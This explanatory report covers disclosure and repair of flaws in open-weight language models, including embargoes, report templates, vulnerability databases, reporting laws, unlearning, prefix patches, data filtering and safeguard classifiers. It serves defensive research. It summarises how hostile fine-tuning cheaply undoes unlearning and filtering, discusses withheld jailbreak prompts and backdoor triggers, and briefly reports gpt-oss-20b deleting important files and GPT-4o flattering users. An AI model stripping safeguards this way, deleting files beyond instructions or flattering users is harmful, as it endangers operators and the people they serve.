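Suppose 1,000 organisations run a flawed model, 300 of them would act on a warning, and attackers will learn of the flaw only when the finder publishes it. A 90-day embargo protects the other 700 from attackers for 90 more days, after which they are as exposed as they would have been without it. Meanwhile, the 300 spend those 90 days running a model with a flaw they could have dealt with. If the flaw does damage without any attacker, the embargo helps nobody unless someone uses the time to prepare a remedy.

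A flaw may not stay secret for 90 days anyway. A 2026 post on a mailing list run by Openwall, a software security project, argues that duplicate reports suggest a flaw is easy to find and "therefore already quasi-public". It adds that working under an embargo can delay the patch. Anyone can test a downloaded model privately, so the developer may not know how many other people have found the same flaw.

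A public warning often doesn't stop developers from using a flawed model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's database had publicly flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the names (22%), spread across more than 5,000 projects. In the code they analysed in detail, they found no sign that developers had checked where a model came from or made it safe before loading it.

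These figures probably overstate the danger. Scanners raise false alarms, some of the code may be older than the warning, and a model's name in a file doesn't prove that anyone still runs it. But when a program downloads a model automatically, its owner may never revisit the model's page and see the warning there.

### When to publish

A finder should usually publish early if the flaw harms operators who have done nothing wrong. When gpt-oss-20b deletes important files after being told to delete 90% of them, no attacker is involved, and an operator who hears of the problem can reword the instruction the same day. A week or two of private discussion is reasonable, so that the developer can check the result and suggest a workaround, but a longer delay mainly leads to more deleted files.

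The decision is harder when publishing the flaw would help people misuse the model, for example by giving them a prompt that gets it to provide instructions for making a weapon. Someone with their own copy and some skill can already train the model to stop refusing, so the prompt helps them little. It is more useful to people who lack that skill or can only reach the model through someone else's service. The finder can publish the name of the model, the kind of failure and a defence, while withholding the working prompt. Delaying even those details makes sense only if someone is using the time, for example to build a filter.

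Someone who finds a hidden backdoor in a model can immediately name the affected file, so that operators know to stop using it, and withhold the trigger phrase, which an attacker would need. Other researchers will still need some way to confirm the claim.

Another option is to warn large operators privately before publishing. A hosting company that runs a model for thousands of customers can protect them all with one filter. But somebody has to decide who counts as large, any recipient may leak the details, and small operators, such as a school running its own copy, hear last. A short, fixed head start would limit these problems. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes a closed mailing list that gives Linux distributors this kind of head start. The list accepts embargoes of up to 14 days, after which the flaw must become public. Hosting companies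 could run a similar list for models.

The finder should set the publication date at the start, because waiting for a fix could mean waiting forever. 0DIN sets no such date for model flaws, and OpenAI sets none for flaws it finds in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI normally publishes with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, the vendor is slow to act, or contacting the vendor would be futile. These are sensible reasons to end an embargo early, and the last will often apply to models whose makers have stopped answering.

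### Who else needs to know

The makers of derivatives need to hear about a flaw because their models may have inherited it. Nguyen and colleagues traced 419 fine-tuned derivatives of the flagged models, along with 185 software packages and more than 1,200 hosted applications that refer to them. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads, 24 derivatives and 82 hosted applications. A finder can look for derivatives the same way, using the Hugging Face tag that names a model's parent, but this misses derivatives whose makers left the tag out. The finder should also test a few derivatives, since fine-tuning can remove a flaw.

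Other developers need to know whether their models share the weakness. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so the finder has to contact each developer. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) can take over some of that work, but vendors can still get unequal notice. In its two-jailbreak case, by CERT/CC's own dates, five of the seven vendors had 50 days' notice before publication, Meta had 38, and X had 17.

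### An industry-wide disclosure

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at Cambridge, had an unusual chance to compare how software companies and AI companies respond to reports of similar flaws. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) introduces their study of two attacks. Trojan Source uses invisible control characters to make a program look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer runs something else. Bad Characters uses similar tricks on language models, so that a translation comes out wrong or a filter misses hate speech.

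Trojan Source was disclosed privately to 13 organisations at first, and eventually to 19, under a 99-day embargo that ended on 1 November 2021. Boucher lists three code-hosting sites, four code editors and four programming-language projects that added at least partial protection. The share of warned organisations that added protection isn't 11 out of 19, because some of the 11 had received no private warning. The developers of the Julia language, for example, learned of the flaw only when it became public. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug".

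The response to Bad Characters was much worse. The researchers notified the makers of the language models they had fooled and suggested defences, including cleaning up text before it reaches the model. More than two years later, the companies had made virtually no changes, except that Google appeared to have made its translation service resistant to some of the tricks. Piao and colleagues cite this case as evidence that AI vendors respond poorly.

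Boucher suggests that retraining is expensive, and that security staff and machine-learning staff each expect the other to fix the problem. Cost can't be the whole explanation, because cleaning the input needs no retraining. The two disclosures also differed in ways unrelated to AI. The Trojan Source report had CVE identifiers and a public deadline, and Boucher noticed that recipients gave the report more attention once it had the identifiers. For Bad Characters, the researchers simply wrote to contacts at each company. Some of the difference in response may therefore come from pressure, which people reporting flaws in open weights could also apply.

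Bug bounties can work against this kind of coordination. Nine of the first 13 recipients of the Trojan Source report had bounty programmes, and five paid a total of $11,232. But companies typically don't pay for flaws that reach them through CERT/CC, so a finder who wants the money has a reason to report to companies with bounties first and the others later. Boucher recommends that companies pay for coordinated reports too.

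### What a flaw report should contain

A report that goes to several organisations has to suit all of them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name, or left other details to a free-text box, and only two asked whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to.

Their own system, FLARE-AI, begins with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone exploit it maliciously, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If it does involve such material, the form stops and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the reporter fills in up to 30 fields, six of them required. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that software can read. The reporter can keep the file or have the system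 send it to any of dozens of developers, databases and coordinators.

Cattell and colleagues propose a shorter template. The reporter names the vendor and system, describes the flaw, provides sample inputs and outputs, explains how the flaw contradicts the model card, and says whether the error is a one-off or systematic.

The example below combines the two for an invented flaw in an invented model, Heron 8B. It also adds details that matter for open weights: the exact file, the software around it, and any derivatives the reporter tested. The hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash and any change to a file produces a different one.

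| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter and date | A. Lopes, maintenance engineer, 3 November 2026 |
| Model | Heron 8B, second release, with the hash of each weight file |
| Set-up | Official chat template; loader name and version; random seed 7 |
| Type | Systematic error; no known injury; no attacker needed |
| Description | In Portuguese summaries of safety notices, the model sometimes drops the word "not", turning a ban into an instruction |
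| Conflict with the model card | The card lists Portuguese technical summaries as a supported use |
| Evidence | 46 failures in 400 Portuguese notices; 4 in 400 English translations of them; all outputs attached |
| How to reproduce | Run the attached script, which marks a failure when a summary reverses a ban |
| Possible harm | Injury to workers who follow the summary |
| Derivatives tested | Compressed version: 44 failures in 400; version fine-tuned on Portuguese: 3 in 400 |
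| Workaround | Ask for a list of all bans before the summary: 9 failures in 400 |
| Also told | Makers of both derivatives; two hosting companies |
| Publication | In 14 days, in full |

Operators could use most of this report directly. An operator running the compressed version would learn that it has the same problem and could apply the workaround without waiting for the developer.

FLARE-AI handles derivative models less well. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning, so for now the reporter has to find and contact the makers of derivatives.

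Cattell and colleagues also propose that, after someone submits a report, the vendor should check that the samples support the claim and then decide whether the behaviour violates the model card. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel. The panel is important for hosted models because sometimes only the vendor can check whether a flaw exists. With open weights, the panel can run the script itself and need not rely on the vendor's data.

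They also want a model's scope to grow automatically when an unplanned use becomes common, for instance once it passes a set number of deployments. This proposal is harder to apply to open weights because the developer can't count private deployments. The developer could count references in public code, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but that would miss most companies' internal use.

### Public databases

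Once a flaw is public, an operator should be able to look up a downloaded file and see what is wrong with it. Existing databases rarely allow this.

Heron's missing "not" would not qualify for the CVE catalogue because it has no effect on security. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, also advise against assigning identifiers to ways around "inherently imperfect" defences. That probably excludes most jailbreaks, since no developer claims that trained refusals always work.

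It is less clear whether backdoored weights count as a vulnerability. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, a post for Palo Alto Networks, Klein and Nygate (2026) complain that the programme has historically excluded backdoored models and poisoned datasets. Under the August rules, a product that someone has modified to be malicious "may" count as a vulnerability, so an organisation that assigns identifiers can accept or reject such a model. At the CVE Board (2025), a working group drafting AI guidance shared NVIDIA's view that most problems arise in applications, which suggests that few weight files will get identifiers.

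Operators might not learn about a flaw even if it has an identifier. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for tracking the parts of an AI system, points out that model cards don't include CVE information. Software inventories can list a component's known vulnerabilities, but they don't show which models depend on that component.

CERT/CC accepts reports of jailbreaks, but its entries are too vague to match to a specific model file. Its note on the two jailbreaks names services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, without model versions. In the machine-readable copy, CERT/CC warns that the note mainly identifies vendors, not specific products. The note marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the jailbreaks, although DeepSeek's own statement calls the finding a traditional jailbreak. That label could easily mislead an operator running DeepSeek R1. CERT/CC's entries on software can be more precise. For example,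 its *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) names both the program and the faulty component.

AVID is the best place to publish the Heron flaw, because it covers failures of general-purpose AI, whether or not they affect security. AVID uses "report" for a single documented occurrence and "vulnerability" for a failure that recurs. The database is small, however. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, not including reports.

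The AI Incident Database, the news-based collection that Piao and colleagues used, is larger and held 1,130 incidents by December 2024. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE programme, also collects reports of attacks on AI systems through its own form, but Longpre and colleagues found no way for those reports to become public.

| Record | Would it take the Heron flaw? | Would it take backdoored weights? | Can an operator match an entry to a file? |
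|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | No | Possibly | Only if the record names the file |
| CERT/CC | Unlikely, because there is no security problem | Probably | Usually only to a vendor |
| AVID | Yes | Yes | To a named model, but not reliably to a file |
| AI Incident Database | Probably only after news coverage | Probably only after news coverage | Rarely, because entries describe events |
| MITRE's incident form | Unlikely, because there is no attacker | Yes, after an attack | No, because there is no public entry |

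Adding file hashes to these records would take little work, and an operator's software could then check for known flaws automatically. But compressing or converting a model changes its hash, so this check would miss most derivatives. An entry should therefore also name the original model and include a test, like the script in the Heron report, that an operator can run on any version.

### Legal duties to report

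Several laws require developers, manufacturers and sometimes operators to report problems, but most of these duties begin only after serious harm or an attack. An outsider who finds a flaw can report it but generally has no duty to do so.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
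| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | First warning within 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Providers of network products | Security vulnerabilities | Two days |

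The EU AI Act exempts many open models from some of its documentation requirements, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Meta released the model before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a flaw that hasn't yet caused such harm doesn't count.

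The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. An organisation that uses one must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. This duty could cover an operator who builds such a system on downloaded weights, which matters because the operator is often the only one who knows what happened. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk rules.

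The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026. They don't cover free software that its maker doesn't commercialise. The Act defines software as computer code, which fits the program that loads a model better than the file of parameters. A company that sells a product containing an open model is more clearly covered. If attackers exploit a vulnerability in the product, the company must report it and tell affected users, wherever the model came from.

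California's law covers a narrow set of events, including harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Developers who release model weights may struggle to comply because they can't see how people use the copies and may learn of an incident from the news.

None of the four laws would require anyone to report the Heron flaw, since the model is small, nobody has been hurt and no attacker is involved. Longpre and colleagues say that FLARE-AI isn't designed for reporting to regulators, so a developer can't rely on it to meet a legal duty to report.

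Outsiders also have some official channels. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone can voluntarily report a vulnerability to a national response team or the EU's cybersecurity agency. SB 53 required California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Anyone who believes a company has broken the AI Act's rules can complain to a national authority.

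China goes further and restricts what outsiders may publish. Someone who finds a security vulnerability in a network product normally may not reveal it before the provider offers a fix, and may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the provider. It isn't clear that model weights count as a network product. If they do, a researcher in China who finds a backdoor in an open model could not send the unpublished details to CERT/CC in the United States. If the provider never offered a fix, the researcher could publish only after assessing with the provider whether publication was necessary and notifying the government.

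## Issuing a corrected version

Once a developer accepts that a flaw is real, it has to decide what to change. The choice affects how much the fix costs and how many copies it reaches. Operators will probably install a small text file more readily than tens of gigabytes of new weights, which would require them to test the model again.

### Correcting templates and tokenizers

In January 2025, Unsloth found four bugs in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter text model from Microsoft. According to Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025), the tokenizer used the same marker for the start of a text, the end of a text and padding (filler that makes training examples equally long). Phi-4 ended its replies with a different marker, so software didn't detect the end and printed stray markers. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that he had seen the stray text in earlier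 experiments with the model.

The same error could do more damage to derivatives. Fine-tuning software ignores padding when it scores a model's output, so it also ignored the end marker. A model fine-tuned this way might never learn to stop writing. Correcting the tokenizer afterwards doesn't fix such a model, so its developer has to fine-tune it again.

Repairing the original required editing only text files. Unsloth reported that its version, which it had also converted to Llama's architecture, scored at least as well as Microsoft's on a public leaderboard. But a user who compared the scores on individual tests found that the version with both the tokenizer and the template corrected scored higher on two tests and much lower on three others, including mathematics. Developers should therefore test a change to a text file on a range of tasks, as they would test new weights.

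Templates for newer models have similar faults. *fix*, a proposal by the Hugging Face user lucianommartins, lists several in the chat template of Google's Gemma 4. The template dropped the model's earlier reasoning during a series of tool calls, crashed on an empty conversation, and sometimes left a turn's start and end markers unpaired.

Operators who download a corrected template may not be using it. The official guide for the loader vLLM recommends running Gemma 4 with a template that comes with vLLM. In the forum thread *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user found that this template left out the model's reasoning during tool calls, and that removing the template solved the problem. An operator who follows the guide won't benefit from a correction to Google's file until someone also corrects vLLM's.

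### Retraining, unlearning and editing

Developers usually repair a flaw in the weights by training the model further. They collect prompts that trigger the flaw, pair each with a good answer, and adjust the weights to make such answers more likely. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, but operators usually have to download all the weights again, and developers have to check that nothing else got worse.

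The repair may not last in models fine-tuned from the corrected version. *DataShield* (2026) reports experiments in which models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Llama 3 showed no obvious loss of safety, while Qwen2.5 became much less safe. Removing the 20% of examples that seemed most likely to weaken safety helped, but some models were still much less safe than the originals. So someone who fine-tunes a corrected Qwen model on harmless data could undo part of the correction without noticing.

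Unlearning aims to suppress knowledge in a finished model. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that text on a dangerous subject no longer produces its usual internal activity, while activity on other subjects stays much the same. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it on a 6.9-billion-parameter model to suppress knowledge of biology related to weapons. It worked well on ordinary questions, and even stopped the model from using an answer in a passage it had just read. But the suppression quickly failed when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles that weren't about weapons.

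Deliberate attacks also take little compute. Casper and colleagues found that even the best unlearning and safety training withstands only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outsiders test it, and that many methods fail within dozens of steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Editing is a narrower repair. The developer changes the parameters that most affect a particular belief, or fine-tunes the model on documents that contradict it. This seems a good fit for the model that falsely attributes a fraud conviction to a councillor, because the developer wants to change only that claim. But Casper and colleagues warn that edits often fail to carry over to differently worded questions and can disturb related beliefs. The edited model might give the right answer when asked directly about the conviction but still mention it in a summary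 of the councillor's career. A developer should test the model with many such prompts before telling the councillor that the problem is solved.

Editing is also hard to do on a large scale. O'Brien and colleagues tried to suppress dangerous biology by adding documents full of false information to a late stage of training. They found no convincing benefit over leaving out the real information, and training on the false documents often raised the model's scores on the dangerous subject. They suspect the documents made the model better at guessing answers to biology questions.

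### Adapters and prefix patches

A developer can also leave the original weights alone and publish a small addition. The most common kind is a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices that adjusts the calculations inside the model's layers. An operator can load the adapter alongside the model or merge it permanently into the weights.

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tested something smaller, a patch made of 50 vectors that the loader places in front of every input. A model turns each token it reads into a vector, so the patch works like 50 extra tokens at the start of the prompt, except that training can set the vectors to values that no real token has. For Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has about 205,000 numbers and takes up around 400 kilobytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the full model.

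To make the patch, the researchers needed a second model that already behaved better. They first trained the vectors to make the flawed model imitate the better model's answers. Then they trained the vectors on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, to make the better answer more likely. They discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally safe or the better one was still unsafe. The second model can come from a different family, and the developer needs only its answers, not its weights.

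They compared the patch with two LoRA adapters on Llama 2 7B, using prompts that tend to provoke toxic text:

| Repair | Numbers added | Training time | Overhead when running | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger adapter | 40 million | 2.3 hours | 24% | 73% |
| Smallest adapter | 2.5 million | 2.0 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 1.7 hours | 2.5% | 69% |

Arif and colleagues emphasise that their patch, a prefix, is about 200 times smaller than an adapter, but this compares it with the larger adapter, which reduced toxicity slightly more. The smallest adapter matched the patch's result with about 12 times as many parameters, and it is still only a few megabytes. Merging an adapter into the weights also removes the extra computation it adds when the model runs. The prefix's main advantage is that operators can add or remove it without changing the model.

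The patches had little effect on a general knowledge test. They worked better than a written instruction to "Generate safe responses", which made only a marginal difference to toxicity. The researchers also tested patches for gender bias and for compliance with harmful requests, but not for factual errors, so a patch might not stop a model from inventing a conviction.

Patching a model is less like patching software when the model needs several patches. On a separate set of prompts, one patch reduced the rate of toxic output from 100% to 43%. When Arif and colleagues tried to fix gender bias as well, averaging the two patches brought the toxic rate back to 100%, and training a second patch to follow the first gave 83%. The best method was to keep training the first patch on the bias problem while mixing in toxicity examples, which gave 58% and reduced one measure of bias almost to zero. The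 researchers conclude that simply joining patches can handle several risks, but the 83% result doesn't support this. A developer would do better to train one new patch for all the known flaws each time, and check that it still fixes the old ones.

An operator also needs to know that the patch exists and to have a loader that can place the vectors in front of the input. A prefix trained for one model may work less well on a derivative, because fine-tuning changes how a model responds to its input.

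### Fixes that only a later model can have

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. A developer can keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by filtering out documents about it before pretraining. The developer can't filter that knowledge out of a finished model, because it is spread across the model's parameters and mixed with everything else the model learned. Repeating pretraining without those documents produces a different model, and adapters made for the old weights won't fit it properly.

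Repeating pretraining is expensive. According to Stanford CRFM's report on Meta, pretraining the two Llama 4 models took 7.38 million GPU-hours, or about a month on 10,000 GPUs. A developer won't spend that to fix one flaw in a model it has already released, but it can add a filter to the next model for much less.

O'Brien and colleagues built such a filter. It searched each document for terms related to biological threats, and a small classifier decided whether to remove those with at least two. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats, with no visible loss of other abilities, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Unlike the protection from circuit breaking, the protection from filtering also survived fine-tuning on Wikipedia, so a derivative for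 ordinary use should keep it.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example by putting a scientific paper in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking reduced this problem, but that no combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning attack of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing time. They assume that the attacker already has suitable training text and knows how to fine-tune a model, and meeting those two conditions may be harder than finding the money.

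Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting the properties of viruses, then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences. Restoring this ability in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79. It took three to six times as much computation as in a model with 650 million parameters, so filtering may be harder to undo in larger models, but the cost is still too low to deter anyone who has the data and a serious purpose.

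Filtering might work better if training also suppresses what the model learns about the dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, once every 50 training steps, used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With a model of about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring its predictions up to the level of an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by unlearning. The model trained with suppression also lost some knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine.

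Requiring twenty times more fine-tuning is a large relative improvement, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining text, so the attack still takes little compute at this scale.

Developers can also improve filtering by hiding individual medical words and phrases from the model instead of removing whole documents. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, this roughly doubled the fine-tuning an attacker needed for the largest model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says a developer could later train the missing content back in for trusted users at reasonable cost, so the loss from a filter that removes too much need not be permanent.

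Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. Filtering probably wouldn't stop a model from flattering its users either, because this can come from later training, as it did with GPT-4o.

### Repairs by outsiders

Anyone who has the weights can attempt a repair. In March 2024, Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* listed eight problems with Google's first Gemma models and the software that ran them, including a missing marker at the start of the text and arithmetic that was too imprecise. Hugging Face had already fixed one in its Transformers library, and a proposed fix for another was awaiting a decision. Only Unsloth's own free notebooks included all the corrections, so people using other software still had the remaining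 faults.

Microsoft adopted Unsloth's correction to the Phi-4 tokenizer, but a user complained in *Request to fix bugs quicker next time* that this had taken almost a month, and that many people now had a faulty copy and "will probably never update it". The delay matters because many people copy a new model and make derivatives in its first weeks, when it attracts the most attention.

The correction didn't spread to those derivatives automatically. In *Unsloth Tokenizer Bug Fizes*, a user asked the maker of an "abliterated" Phi-4, a version with its refusals removed, to add the fix. The maker did so but hadn't yet checked the result. If a developer releases a fix like this together with stronger refusals, operators who would have installed the fix alone may not install the release.

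DeepSeek-R1 avoided or distorted subjects that the Chinese government censors, and two companies have tried to fix this. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* called it the model's main limitation. The search company Perplexity trained the model further to answer questions on these subjects and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which people and language models judged whether the answers were evasive. Perplexity also tested mathematics and reasoning and reported that the model had kept these abilities.

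Microsoft made its own version, MAI-DS-R1, using 110,000 examples about safety and refusals and about 350,000 in several languages on subjects where people had reported bias. According to Microsoft's *MAI DS R1* catalogue entry, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for these examples, which may have helped preserve its style of reasoning. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that the new version answers most of the questions R1 had blocked and does better than R1 1776 on safety tests.

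Microsoft's comparison suggests that Perplexity's repaired model may answer too many harmful requests. Perplexity may not have introduced this fault, because the original R1 may have answered just as many. Both companies tested their own work, so an operator choosing between the versions would learn more from an independent test of all three.

DeepSeek is unlikely to adopt either repair, because Chinese rules restrict what AI services may say about these subjects. It may not see the censored answers as a flaw. Most people therefore get a repaired version only if they look for one, and few seem to have done so. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that the original R1 was the most downloaded model created in the year to August 2025. Neither repaired version was in the top ten.

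An outsider may also stop maintaining a repair. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1 / data_summary_card.md* says the company is not collecting new data to update the model. OpenRouter connects users to companies that host models, and by January 2026 its *MAI DS R1* page showed that no provider had offered the model since 12 December 2025. People can still run it themselves, but someone who relied on a hosted copy had to find another model.

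### How a fix reaches other copies

The work needed to spread a fix depends on the kind of copy:

| Copy | Corrected text file | Corrected weights |
|---|---|---|
| New download of the latest version | Arrives automatically | Arrive automatically if the developer keeps the same repository |
| Pinned version, fixed by the operator at a particular date | Operator must choose the new version | Operator must choose the new version |
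| Compressed copy | Repackager must update it, and users must download it again | Repackager must compress the new weights, and users must download them again |
| Fine-tune | Maker can usually copy the file across | Maker must usually repeat the fine-tuning |
| Merge | Maker can often copy the file across | Maker must usually repeat the merge |

Operators often have good reasons to pin a version, since an unexpected change to a model could break their application. But those who do have to watch for corrections themselves.

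Developers make a corrected version harder to distribute when they publish it under a new name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) describes developers who use a separate repository for each release, and reports that 57% of major versions and 65% of minor versions are missing from their owners' repositories. If the correction is in a new repository, software that automatically fetches the latest files from the old one will not download it.

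Many people don't download models from the developer. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in the records that Longpre and colleagues analysed. In their sample of popular models, about 12% of downloads in 2025 were of compressed models, about 9% were of models made with small adapters and similar methods, and just over 1% were of merges.

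A repackager can spread a fix widely by updating a few files. According to a change log on a Palo Alto Networks site, the user danielhanchen added Google's official template update to a compressed copy of Gemma 4 on 24 July 2026. Everyone who downloaded the copy after that got the new template, but people who already had the copy needed to download it again.

Fine-tunes can pass a flaw down through several generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the derivatives of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. People had made 18 of these directly from IBM's model, 13 by compressing it and five by fine-tuning it. The other 128 all descended from two of the fine-tunes. If the makers of those two ignored a correction from IBM, it would probably never reach the 128 models below them,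 so IBM could considerably improve its chances by contacting both makers directly.

To do that, a developer has to know which models are derivatives. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent. Some of the rest have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that nobody verifies the parents that makers do name. It proposes identifying related models by comparing samples of their weights, and estimating how much of each parent went into a merge. A developer could use this to find people who need a correction, though a false match would lead it to tell someone wrongly that their model had inherited the flaw.

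A warning in the original model card is a poor substitute for direct contact because it may not be carried over to the cards of derivative models. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is, on average, about half as long as its parent's.

Automated downloads also make it hard to tell how many operators have installed a correction. Longpre and colleagues found that outdated software keeps downloading old models without really using them, which inflates those models' download counts.

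### How much use a fix repairs

Suppose, as an invented example, that direct copies account for 60% of a model's use and derivatives for the other 40%. Half of the use of direct copies moves to the corrected version, but only 5% of the use of derivatives gets the correction. The fix works 80% of the time.

The correction then reaches 30% of all use through direct copies (60% × 50%) and 2% through derivatives (40% × 5%). Because it works only 80% of the time, it repairs 80% of that 32%, or about 26% of all use. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

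| Assumption changed | Use repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The fix always works | 32% |
| Half the use of derivatives is of one repackager's copies, and half of that use gets the correction | 33% |
| All use of direct copies moves to the corrected version | 50% |

In this example, persuading one repackager to update its files achieves slightly more than making the fix work perfectly. A developer whose fix works fairly well might therefore do more good by contacting repackagers than by spending another month on training.

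The calculation treats all use as equally important, which is reasonable for a flaw that harms operators by accident. If a model sometimes deletes the wrong files, fixing the flaw in 26% of the model's use should prevent roughly 26% of the losses. The calculation would be misleading for a jailbreak, because people who want the forbidden answers can keep the old version.

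## Safeguard classifiers as a fix outside the model

An operator who can't or won't install new weights can use a safeguard classifier to check the flawed model's inputs and outputs. The classifier is usually a language model trained to judge text, often smaller than the model it protects. Because it doesn't use or change the main model's weights, the same classifier works with the original model, a compressed copy or a fine-tune whose maker ignored the developer's correction.

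### How a classifier wraps a model

In the school's homework helper, for example, a pupil's message would first go to the classifier, which scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold the school has chosen, the application blocks the message and shows a fixed refusal. Otherwise the main model writes a reply, and the classifier also checks the reply before the pupil sees it.

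Llama Guard 4, Meta's 12-billion-parameter classifier, writes "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the kinds of harm it found. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* catalogue entry explains that the previous version's score was the probability that its first word would be "unsafe". With a threshold of 0.5, the application would block a message that scores 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would let that message through, so the application would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful messages.

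An input check blocks a bad request before it reaches the main model. An output check lets the main model answer and blocks the reply only if it is unsafe, so a risky question can still get a safe answer. According to the model card in DeepInfra's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, input checks prevented more violations in Meta's internal tests but also caused more refusals. Only an output check can catch a harmful reply to an innocent request, such as when someone asks who sits on the local council and the model invents a criminal conviction for one of the members.

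Instead of blocking text that the classifier flags, the application can send it to a member of staff or just record it. This is safer when a wrongly blocked answer could do harm.

### Fixed categories and written policies

Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to recognise 14 categories of harm, from violent crime to false information about voting. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that operators can edit the category descriptions in the classifier's prompt, but the classifier was trained mainly on the original 14. Defamation is one of these and seems to fit the councillor's case, but Meta warns that judging it may require up-to-date facts, and the classifier cannot look up whether the councillor was convicted.

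OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a written policy from the operator along with the text to check, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. An operator could write "Flag any statement that this councillor has a criminal conviction", and the classifier could flag the false claim without any other information about the councillor's record.

This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) acknowledges that the model is slow and needs a lot of computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the company's own test with several policies at once. The larger version got every policy right for 46.3% of the texts and the smaller for 43.6%, compared with about 32% for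 the ordinary gpt-oss models. The measure is strict, since one wrong verdict makes the whole answer wrong, but an operator with many policies might do better to check them separately.

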